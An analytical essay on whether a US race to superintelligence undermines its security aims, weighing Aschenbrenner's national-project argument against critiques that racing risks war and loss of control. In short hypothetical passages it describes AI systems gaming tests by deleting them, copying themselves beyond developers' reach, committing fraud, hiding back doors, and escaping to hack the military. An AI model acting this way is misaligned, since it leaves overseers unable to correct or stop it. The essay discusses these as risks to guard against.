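# Does racing to superintelligence defeat its own security aims?

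## What a race to superintelligence means and who has proposed one

A race to superintelligence is a contest between states, or between companies with states behind them, to build an AI far more capable than any human before a rival does. The states are nearly always the United States and China. Supporters in US politics and the AI industry expect that the first country to build one will gain a military and economic position that nobody else could challenge, and they want that country to be the United States. Critics think the hurry itself is the greatest danger. People on both sides use the words "race", "lead" and "winning" for quite different aims.

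### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one task. AGI would be a single system that could draft a contract as well as a good lawyer, find the fault in a bank's software, and do most other office and laboratory work. People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outdoing humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. They add that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived.

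Superintelligence is AI well beyond AGI, far exceeding humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of fieldmice. Such a system could, for example, do in a few weeks weapons research that would take a national laboratory decades. Nobody has built one. AGI and superintelligence are often discussed together because of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, in which AI systems good enough to do AI research build better AI systems, which do better research, and so on very quickly. If that happens, the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, and a race to one is in effect a race to the other. If it doesn't, a country could have AGI for years without having superintelligence.

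Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A coding agent rewarded for making every test pass is misaligned in a small way if it learns to delete the tests, and engineers who notice can retrain it. Loss of control means humans can no longer correct or stop an AI that acts against their intentions. For example, developers would lose control of such an AI if it copied itself onto servers they could not reach, because switching off the original would not stop the copies.

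Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI, in effect a very large file. Anyone who copies the file has the AI without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and modify. A state that hoped to keep a superintelligence to itself would have to guard the weights at least as closely as it guards warhead designs.

A decisive military advantage is enough power to overcome every rival, including by neutralising its nuclear deterrent. The usual examples are an AI that could find all of an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or one that could design a missile defence that stopped every missile. Superintelligence might not provide such an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence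 would struggle to defeat. Others expect spies to make any such advantage short-lived.

### Three aims that go by one name

When an American official talks of winning the AI race, he may mean any of three things.

One goal of an AI race is a general technological lead, with the best chips, the most data centres and the models that other countries choose to buy. This lead is a matter of degree, as it is in aircraft. A rival a few months behind still has plenty of AI, and the leader is still better off than it would be in second place.

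A lead in AGI is narrower because it concerns one capability and when each side gets it. Being second is worse here but not necessarily fatal, since a country that is a few months behind still gets AGI.

Some people believe superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, so whoever got it first could stop anyone else from getting it. On this view, coming second would be worthless, which makes the race different in kind from other races. A government that believes this may give a project a mandate to win, meaning an instruction to get superintelligence first, with no lesser result counting as success.

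In practice, these aims differ in how much room they leave for stopping when something goes wrong. A government that wants a general lead can hold back one dangerous model for three months and still have the largest chip industry in the world. A government that wants to be first to AGI can accept the same delay if its nearest rival is more than three months behind. A project under a mandate to win can stop only if its managers are confident of their lead, and they will rarely have good information about a secret rival.

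### How the race entered US policy

American worry about Chinese AI goes back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, traces this worry from that point. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a five-fold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Most of these steps still fitted the aim of a general lead in AI. After ChatGPT was released that November, a more specific belief spread among officials that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever had it first dominate for good. Two essays in 2024 brought this belief to a wider public,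 one by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted a national project.

Transformer attributes much of this to companies that stood to gain contracts and lighter regulation, though it allows that some advocates are sincere. The commercial motive is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

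The first official body to call explicitly for a race was the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved that November, is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation includes two measures. One would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The other would give the AI industry's orders a "DX Rating", the top grade in the Pentagon's priority system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The recommendation sets no conditions about alignment or control.

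The Commission can only advise, and its proposal is less clear than it looks about what the program should acquire. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, which is close to the ordinary meaning. They then added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which goes much of the way to superintelligence. The goal they named was "U.S. AGI leadership", which does not quite mean that coming first was the only acceptable result. Axios (2025) summarized the proposal as a project to be the first to achieve AGI, a fair reading of "racing". On the day of publication, a journalist at The Obsolete Newsletter complained that the whole proposal rested on "threadbare evidence".

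The White House published *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) in July of that year. It opens with a statement by President Trump that the country must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, the officials Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio explain that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It seeks dominance through industrial policy, with fewer regulations on private developers, faster permits for data centres and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of the chip controls against adversaries.

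The White House encouraged American developers to publish open-weight models, saying that these could become global standards. This fits badly with a race to superintelligence, because a government that expected the leading AI to give its owner a decisive military advantage would hardly want anyone to publish the weights. Other passages, on data centres that can withstand attack by the most capable foreign states and on collecting intelligence about foreign frontier AI, would better suit a national project. The White House also asked for research into the interpretability and control of AI, and conceded that engineers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular output. Its stated reason for the research was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, and it did not discuss humans losing control of an AI system.

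On 24 November 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which the Federal Register printed as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He described a "race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project, but he ordered a platform for scientific research. The Energy Department is to join its supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets to commercial computing, train models for particular scientific fields, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. Officials had 60 days to list at least twenty problems, in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show a first working version of the platform on one of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling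 the productivity and impact of American research.

The order neither commissions nor mentions AGI or superintelligence. Companies and universities take part, officials are to look for ways to collaborate internationally, and much of the work depends on funding from Congress. A later government could perhaps use the same computers and agents for a general-purpose AI project, and some of the security rules would carry over, but this would require a new instruction.

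### The government's stance in 2026

Trump's remarks in 2026 went further than his orders. In March his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the country leading in AI would be the leading military power, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. In July Trump told CNBC that whoever was number one would "really win the race", and that guardrails were necessary but should be kept to a minimum, according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026).

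Trump gave the fullest statement in Ireland on 13 September, the day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, said the United States was ahead of China, and wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also argued that winning would help to address the risks. That argument sums up the proponents' case, but he did not explain how it would work. At the United Nations later that month, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and, according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*, extended the slogan to "whoever wins SI" (superintelligence).

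Official references to a "super intelligence" race do not necessarily mean that Trump has committed the country to building machines far cleverer than any human. On 29 September he signed an order that adopted "super intelligence" as the term for artificial intelligence in general, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports, and he told the executive branch to use it in official documents. In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wrote that winning the "global super intelligence race" was a "national security prerogative". He was commenting on the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in the company's offices, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*. Clayton's phrase may mean no more than "AI race" did a month earlier, and officials now have no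 separate term for a machine far cleverer than any human.

The institutions that accompany the new term mostly deal with oversight. At the White House on the same 29 September, Trump and a group of AI executives signed an accord on the companies' responsibilities. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Clayton, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Its report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. One proposal before it would legally require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards, which would be a real change from the Action Plan. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected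 that the Force had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority, Hindustan Times reports. After the group's first meeting in mid-October, Clayton described the policy as "lead and lead responsibly" in an interview summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. At that point, nobody had publicly given the Force the job of building anything.

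### Whether anyone has ordered a win

No public document up to October 2026 contains a mandate to win in the strict sense, which would name superintelligence as the goal, assign a project to achieve it, and treat second place as failure. The Commission asked for a project to develop AGI, which it defined in terms close to superintelligence, but it has no power to order one. The Action Plan and the Genesis order call for a general technological lead.

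The nearest thing to an official proposal is a remark Trump made at the White House on 29 September. He said the race with China would have a winner and a loser, and doubted there could be a second place. *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), a report by the Russian news site MK.ru, adds that he named no deadline or terms. Nobody is obliged to act on the remark, but officials who repeatedly hear the president talk this way can guess how he would take a proposal to wait. Some advocates want a secret project, which would not appear in the Federal Register, so the public record can't rule one out. The record does show that the government relies on private companies to stay ahead, urges them on, and has lately begun to ask them to report accidents.

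Supporters and opponents of a race to superintelligence both say they want the United States to be secure, and most of them take the technology equally seriously. They disagree about whether a race would provide that security. Supporters argue that a hostile state with superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else, so safety lies in having it first. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is yet committed to such a race, answer that the United States might lose, that the race could start a war, and that the winner might be unable to control its AI, in which case it would matter little which country had built it.

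## The case for a secure national project that wins

Trump did not explain how winning the race would make AI safer, but Leopold Aschenbrenner had tried to in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than their makers, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warns that he relies heavily on speculation and projection.

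Aschenbrenner takes the danger of misaligned AI seriously, and his case for racing depends on it. He thinks that careful alignment work needs time, that only a country well ahead of its rivals has time to spare, and that only a government can maintain such a lead. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI reached much the same view after a year's work and more than 100 interviews with AI researchers, intelligence professionals, special forces operators and others. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes how a government project might work, with some passages blacked out.

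### What a lead would be worth

The argument begins with the military advantage that a technological lead can give. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to the coalition's lead of 20 or 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth.

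He argues that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, who might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give as great a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. If there is an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough, because in that time AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it.

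Nuclear weapons would not protect a country that lost the race to superintelligence. The leading country could send swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage its rival's nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States can tolerate falling behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth, but not in superintelligence.

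### The alignment argument in five steps

This much is an argument for winning at almost any price. Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is separate, and he spreads it over four chapters. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Aligning a superintelligence will take time, and developers will need much of that time in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when delay is most costly.
2. Only a developer well ahead of its rivals can afford the delay.
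3. A developer will stay ahead only if foreign spies can't copy its model weights or its research methods.
4. Private companies can't keep out a determined foreign state, and they can't stop racing one another.
5. One heavily guarded national project could do both, and could then give up part of its lead for the sake of safety.

If all five claims are true, anyone who wants an aligned superintelligence should want the United States to build it in a national project and to be far ahead when it does.

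### Why alignment needs time

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach most chatbots to behave. The model produces answers, people rate them, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. In *IIIc. Superalignment* Aschenbrenner says that this method works very well today but will fail once models are much cleverer than the raters. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, the raters can't tell whether the code hides a back door, so they don't know whether to reward or penalise it.

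Developers will also train models by trial and error on long tasks, such as running a business at a profit. Fraud is sometimes profitable, and a model that discovers this will learn to commit fraud unless its developers can spot it.

Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can solve the alignment problem, and he has argued against a pause in AI development. He would start with systems only somewhat better than humans and use several partial methods to align them. An AI assistant could point a human reviewer to the one suspicious line in a million lines of code. Researchers could read the reasoning that a model writes out in English before it answers. Good behaviour on easy problems, which humans can check, might carry over to problems that they can't. He and his colleagues at OpenAI studied this last idea by having a small model supervise a larger one, as humans would have to supervise a superintelligence.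 They found that this method closed part of the performance gap between the two models. Once the first systems seemed trustworthy, millions of copies would do the alignment research for the next, much more capable generation.

During an intelligence explosion, human feedback might go from working well to not working at all in less than a year. Over the same period, the result of a failure would go from a rude answer to an AI that escapes and hacks the military. By the end, AIs doing the research would have replaced the designs that humans had studied, and the new systems would probably no longer reason in English.

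Aschenbrenner expects the people in charge to face ambiguous evidence, such as alignment tests that look fine but come from automated researchers whom nobody fully trusts. They might need to stop for six months, or move a large share of their computing power from making models more capable to making them safe. He also suggests that monitoring the models might take as much computing power as running them, which would slow the project further.

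His evidence for this step is his technical work at OpenAI and a forecast of how fast the explosion would go. Harris and Harris support it with interviews, in which lab researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10% and 80%. Harris and Harris nevertheless expect that a national project could solve the problem well enough for its purposes.

### Why time comes from a lead

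A project with a 24-month lead can pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. A government that thinks a few months could decide the contest will not agree to pause with so small a lead. Aschenbrenner makes this point by comparing a two-year lead with a two-month lead, as illustrations rather than measurements. With a two-month lead, he says, the United States would almost certainly race through its own intelligence explosion with no margin for safety. It might still win, but it would risk destroying itself and everyone else.

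A treaty would be another way to gain time, but he thinks expecting one is fanciful. He contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The Americans and Soviets kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more, and the balance was stable. With AI, a government that secretly broke the agreement might have a decisive advantage within months. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would know the other was too. He adds that governments have struggled even with climate treaties, which ought to be far easier.

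### How a lead can vanish

Building more data centres than China does not help the United States if China can copy the models inside them. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worries most about a theft just before an intelligence explosion, when an American lab has a model that can do AI research by itself. China could run a copy on its own computers and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. The United States would then lose its lead, and with it the time it could have spent on alignment.

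Instead of stealing the finished model, the thieves could take what he calls algorithmic secrets, the ideas for how to train one. He estimates that in a few years these could be worth as much to a lab as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, whereas American export controls raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. An employee could explain the essentials in an hour-long call. These secrets need protection years before the weights do, because researchers are working them out now.

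Aschenbrenner takes an example from the race for the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard begged him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A few months later, in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it was useless. With no American figures to check his result against, the Germans turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project.

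Harris and Harris say the United States has no lead to lose until its labs are secure. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but China can, so the Chinese government may at times know more than the US government about OpenAI's latest work. National security professionals told them the race might end with Chinese spies stealing what they need to reproduce an American lab's work as it nears superintelligence, and saboteurs then slowing the lab down while Chinese companies finish building it.

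Spies could also undo the alignment work. A former Mossad cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American AI superweapon with a Chinese or Russian back door in its weights, which an adversary might plant by tampering with the training data. Because the American engineers could do everything right and still not control such a system, Harris and Harris treat security and control as one problem.

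### Why companies would fall short

Strict security slows a lab down, so the lab may lose customers to rivals that do without it. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. Even if security makes labs 10% slower, the country is far better off with labs that keep their secrets than with labs that work at full speed and have everything stolen.

Even a company willing to secure its model weights might fail. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, if it made this its first priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%. The data centres would need to be cut off from outside networks and guarded as closely as military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring, and several people would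 have to approve any code before it ran. A company can't send an employee to prison for leaking, and it has no equivalent of the National Security Agency to test its defences.

Some of this work must start years ahead. Harris and Harris point out that American data centres rely on Chinese parts, some of which could be used for spying or sabotage, and that moving production home would take years. They doubt that companies will spend enough while the market puts no price on the military uses of superintelligence.

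Competition also makes it hard for a company to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner notes in *IV. The Project* that the Western labs would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead" on alignment, and he expects at least some to refuse. Harris and Harris add that companies have good commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from saying something embarrassing, but the market doesn't reward research into controlling a superintelligence. They conclude that the government would have to pay for most of that research.

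Regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but Aschenbrenner fears that officials used to spending years on a safety standard would be useless in an intelligence explosion, when the situation would change every week and decisions would be more like those made in war. He also objects on principle to private control of superintelligence. He says that nobody would let Elon Musk have the final say over the nuclear arsenal, and that superintelligence will be at least as powerful. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, whereas the special arrangements for governing AI labs failed their first test.

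### What the project would do

Aschenbrenner expects the AI labs, the cloud-computing companies and the government to form a joint venture, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not insist on nationalisation. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the computers. He thinks it was a mistake to keep Congress unaware of the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. After the dangerous period, companies would be free to develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it built the 707 with technology from its bombers.

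Merging the labs would end the race among American companies, so pausing for safety would no longer give a domestic rival the lead. The project's managers would control most of the country's AI computing power and could move much of it to alignment research. They would also see intelligence reports on how close China was. If they had a two-year lead and the alignment test results looked doubtful, they could delay the next training run for six months, which is what Aschenbrenner means by "cashing in" part of a lead.

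Harris and Harris suggest that the people responsible for strategy, security and control should each have to sign off before a training run likely to produce a powerful weapon. A full-time official for AI control would report directly to the head of the project and have some authority over all of it. Researchers would have legal protection if they disagreed openly with their managers about the danger, and the teams working on control would get a large share of the staff and computing power. Harris and Harris also suggest experiments in which some staff use the project's own models to try to deceive others about an important fact. If the deception worked too well, the project would stop letting anyone use the model alone.

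The project would have foreign partners. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on nuclear weapons. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. The United States would make its offer to China once it was clear that the United States would win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and Aschenbrenner expects that Beijing, with no hope of winning, would accept.

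Aschenbrenner is not confident that the government would handle an intelligence explosion competently. In 1940 Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and an American committee at first ignored a British report that the bomb was inevitable. He defends the project as the only sane choice among bad ones. He also predicts that it will happen whether or not anyone recommends it, probably by 2027 or 2028, because no government would leave a weapon like superintelligence to a start-up. He would therefore rather it began a couple of years earlier, while there are still secrets to protect.

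### If the United States holds back

Aschenbrenner argues that others would build superintelligence even if America heeded all these warnings and did not. In 2024 he thought China was behind but quite able to compete, because it could make adequate chips, had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal whatever else it needed.

Chinese developers would face the same alignment problem, and he thinks they might well skip precautions that a responsible American project would take. If America held back, the danger of misaligned AI would remain, and less careful people would be managing it. The same argument applies if an American project moves too slowly. A rival that ignores safety can move faster, so the United States needs a lead big enough to offset that advantage.

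Even if China solved the alignment problem, that might be no comfort. Dictators have always had to worry about coups and uprisings, because they need soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A dictator with robots to do this work, and AI systems to question every citizen with near-perfect lie detectors, could rule for as long as he liked. Perfect alignment would make this worse, because the machines would do exactly what he told them.

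Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and that it might behave responsibly abroad. He would rather not rely on that, given that the party has detained a million Uyghurs and crushed Hong Kong's freedoms. He prefers democracy because he wants people to still be able to discover that they were wrong. This preference does not depend on Americans having better values, and he says he doesn't know what the right values are.

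Harris and Harris also plan for the possibility that China builds a superintelligence first and loses control of it, so they want American spies to follow Chinese research on alignment as closely as research on capabilities. They concede that their programme would be expensive and disruptive, but consider it far better than a world in which China wins or America can't control its own AI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, likewise argues that the free world must win the race to AGI and also avert the existential risks that any winner would still face.

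### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Some people who wanted the democracies to win did not ask for a national project. In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. According to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, he thought "powerful AI", his term for roughly what others call AGI or superintelligence, could fit a century of scientific progress into about a decade.

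Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead and stay there, at least for a while, by building quickly, securing its chip supply and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use its AI for what he called "robust military superiority" and offer its supporters a share of the benefits. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", with the democracies keeping the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both phrases as examples of what would alarm China and Russia. Another critic, the physicist Max Tegmark, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

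Amodei's case for the coalition was mainly about who would hold power once AI worked, whereas Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead to allow time for alignment. Amodei also didn't ask the state to take over the labs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he doubted that our political systems are mature enough for the power AI will give them. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. By September 2026, he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

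### Projects to solve alignment

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, used the Manhattan Project comparison for a different purpose in his May 2023 Politico article, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. He wanted the government to bring together OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and ease the race among themselves. Their experts would help build secure government data centres, cut off from outside networks so that a dangerous AI could not escape.

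Hammond's project would succeed if it found reliable ways to align AI, even if another company or country built the most powerful AI. It might even have reason to share some of those methods with China, since a Chinese AI that nobody controlled would endanger Americans too. Aschenbrenner's project would fail if it solved alignment but China reached superintelligence first.

Harris and Harris are closer to Aschenbrenner. They want AI that would let the United States deny its adversaries the ability to threaten it, and they care about control partly because a weapon that behaves unpredictably is useless. They would use evidence on control to help decide which capabilities the project develops and when, but balance it against the need for speed. They also acknowledge that a superintelligence may be uncontrollable, and say this possibility should weigh heavily in national strategy.

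A single project could also treat winning as optional. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a project whose managers would keep assessing whether they were on course to control systems smarter than humans. They would set risk thresholds in advance and halt development if it reached one, and both the technical staff and the leadership could call an emergency pause. If the evidence suggested that nobody could develop AGI quickly and safely, the project would be free to do something else. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, treats a pause as a delay on the way to superintelligence, and sees the lead as a way to make sure that the United States still gets there first.

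## The case that the race defeats itself

Aschenbrenner's project would have to get well ahead of China and then slow down. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford argue that it would be unlikely to get that far safely. Their paper appeared in December 2024, six months after *Situational Awareness*. They claim that if superintelligence is valuable enough to race for, racing for it endangers the country that does so. The race could start a war or produce an AI that nobody controls, and a project that avoided both could still end American democracy.

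Two later papers extend the argument. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe more dangers of racing and doubt that the winner would gain as much as racers think. They and Matthew Rendall then wrote the October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race. The later papers share two authors and both cite *The Manhattan Trap*, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent papers would be.

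### An argument on the racers' own terms

Katzke and Futerman describe their argument as an internal critique. They accept the racers' premises without defending them and try to show that those premises count against racing. A reader who rejects the premises can reject the conclusion too, but then needs another reason to race.

The first premise is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, that country's military power would have to jump suddenly. If American weapons got a little better each month, China would have time to start its own project or interfere with the American one. The superintelligence would also have to remove China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

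They also assume that governments act rationally, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. Political scientists call the last assumption defensive realism. Advocates of racing need similar assumptions, because they defend the race as self-protection, and because China would not be hurrying to build superintelligence if its government had never thought about it.

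The argument therefore applies to Aschenbrenner but barely to a government that only wants the best chips and the most data centres. Katzke and Futerman say that this kind of general lead was still the main aim of American policy when they wrote, and that a country can pursue it without racing to superintelligence. They also exclude AGI from their argument, because a country might benefit from using AGI throughout its economy whether or not it developed AGI first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) addresses the broader policy. It disputes the idea that a country becomes more secure by dropping safety rules to stay ahead, and concludes that racing without rules spreads dangerous technologies beyond anyone's control.

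### War, and the dilemma about spying

A nuclear power deters attack because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a joint statement to give priority to weapons that could survive such a strike, so that neither would gain by striking first. A superintelligence that could find or disable those weapons would remove this deterrent.

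Katzke and Futerman infer that China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their survival even before it was finished. The two countries might attack its data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not escalate. They would have to act before the project succeeded because, by assumption, nobody could stop a country that already had superintelligence. Analysts disagree about whether any government would take that risk.

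Aschenbrenner proposes very heavy security to stop Chinese spying, and Katzke and Futerman think this leads to a dilemma. If the security fails, China copies the work and keeps up, and the United States loses the lead that was supposed to give it time for careful alignment. If the security works, China can't catch up by stealing, so it has more reason to use force. Moving the computers and researchers to a few guarded sites would also mean an attacker needed to hit fewer places.

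They consider three ways in which a project might still avoid a serious risk of war.

The first is that China's leaders might not realise what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States would then have no reason to race. That doesn't seem to follow, because an American president might expect China to realise it in two years and want to finish before then. But a huge American project would itself be likely to alert China.

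The second is to mislead China about how close the project is to success. This would be hard, because foreign intelligence agencies could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

The third is that China might think its own chances of winning were too good to risk a war. That would require a close race, with both countries putting nearly everything into finishing first. The United States would then have none of the spare time that Aschenbrenner wants for a six-month pause. A lead big enough to allow that pause may be big enough to frighten China into attacking.

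This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, but the dilemma leaves out some possibilities. China might steal enough to stay hopeful while remaining some months behind. It might also steal nothing and still decide that attacking a nuclear power was the worse option. Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that war is most plausible when the leading country can't make such a promise credible, and a country about to become invincible would find that difficult.

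A race might also cause a war that nobody planned. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let an AI decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and enter a war expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

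Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country might put its nuclear forces on higher alert merely because it believed that an enemy's AI had found its submarines. Unlike a deliberate attack on a superintelligence project, such wars could happen even if superintelligence never gave anyone a decisive advantage. They also don't require governments to be well informed, because they depend on confusion and haste.

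### From a mandate to win to a misaligned AI

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the project gets close to superintelligence without a war, the racers' own premise makes losing control both worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. Unlike nuclear weapons, which someone has to launch, a superintelligence could act by itself.

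They say they take no position on how probable loss of control is, only that it is more probable if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage and countries race for it. But in one summary sentence they call the probability "high", which does not follow from this argument. The argument would be the same whether a race doubled the risk from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

The argument is made about races between states, but it applies most strongly to a project with a mandate to win, because its managers fail at their only task if they pause and a rival overtakes them. The argument takes several steps to get from that mandate to a misaligned AI, and the support offered for some steps is much better than for others.

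Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, because the winner's AI would have to beat its rivals' AIs as well as their armies. If progress is that fast, methods for controlling one model might fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to invent others.

Racers answer that alignment researchers need capable models to study and to help with the work, so a country that slows AI down slows alignment research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply by counting the research done at each level of capability. Suppose developers normally use a model for a year before replacing it with a much better one, and a race cuts this to six months. Safety researchers then have half as long to learn from each model, so they will have done less research by the time models reach any given level, including the dangerous ones.

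I find this reply convincing if the race speeds up every stage equally. Aschenbrenner wants to go fast early and slow down near the end, which could give researchers more time with the models that matter most. His plan depends on the project actually slowing down.

**Less effort on safety.** A race encourages governments to move people and computing power from controlling AI to making it more capable. Katzke and Futerman give this step one sentence, supported by a mathematical model from 2013 and by simulation games. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat it as an assumption that many others have defended. They define racing as acting mainly to get AGI sooner than others, and infer that a racer is willing to give up some safety. But a project that was far ahead and spent half its computing power on alignment might not be racing in this sense, although Aschenbrenner would certainly say it was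 trying to win. The critics can't rule out such a project by definition, so they need evidence about how people behave under competition, and these papers contain little original evidence.

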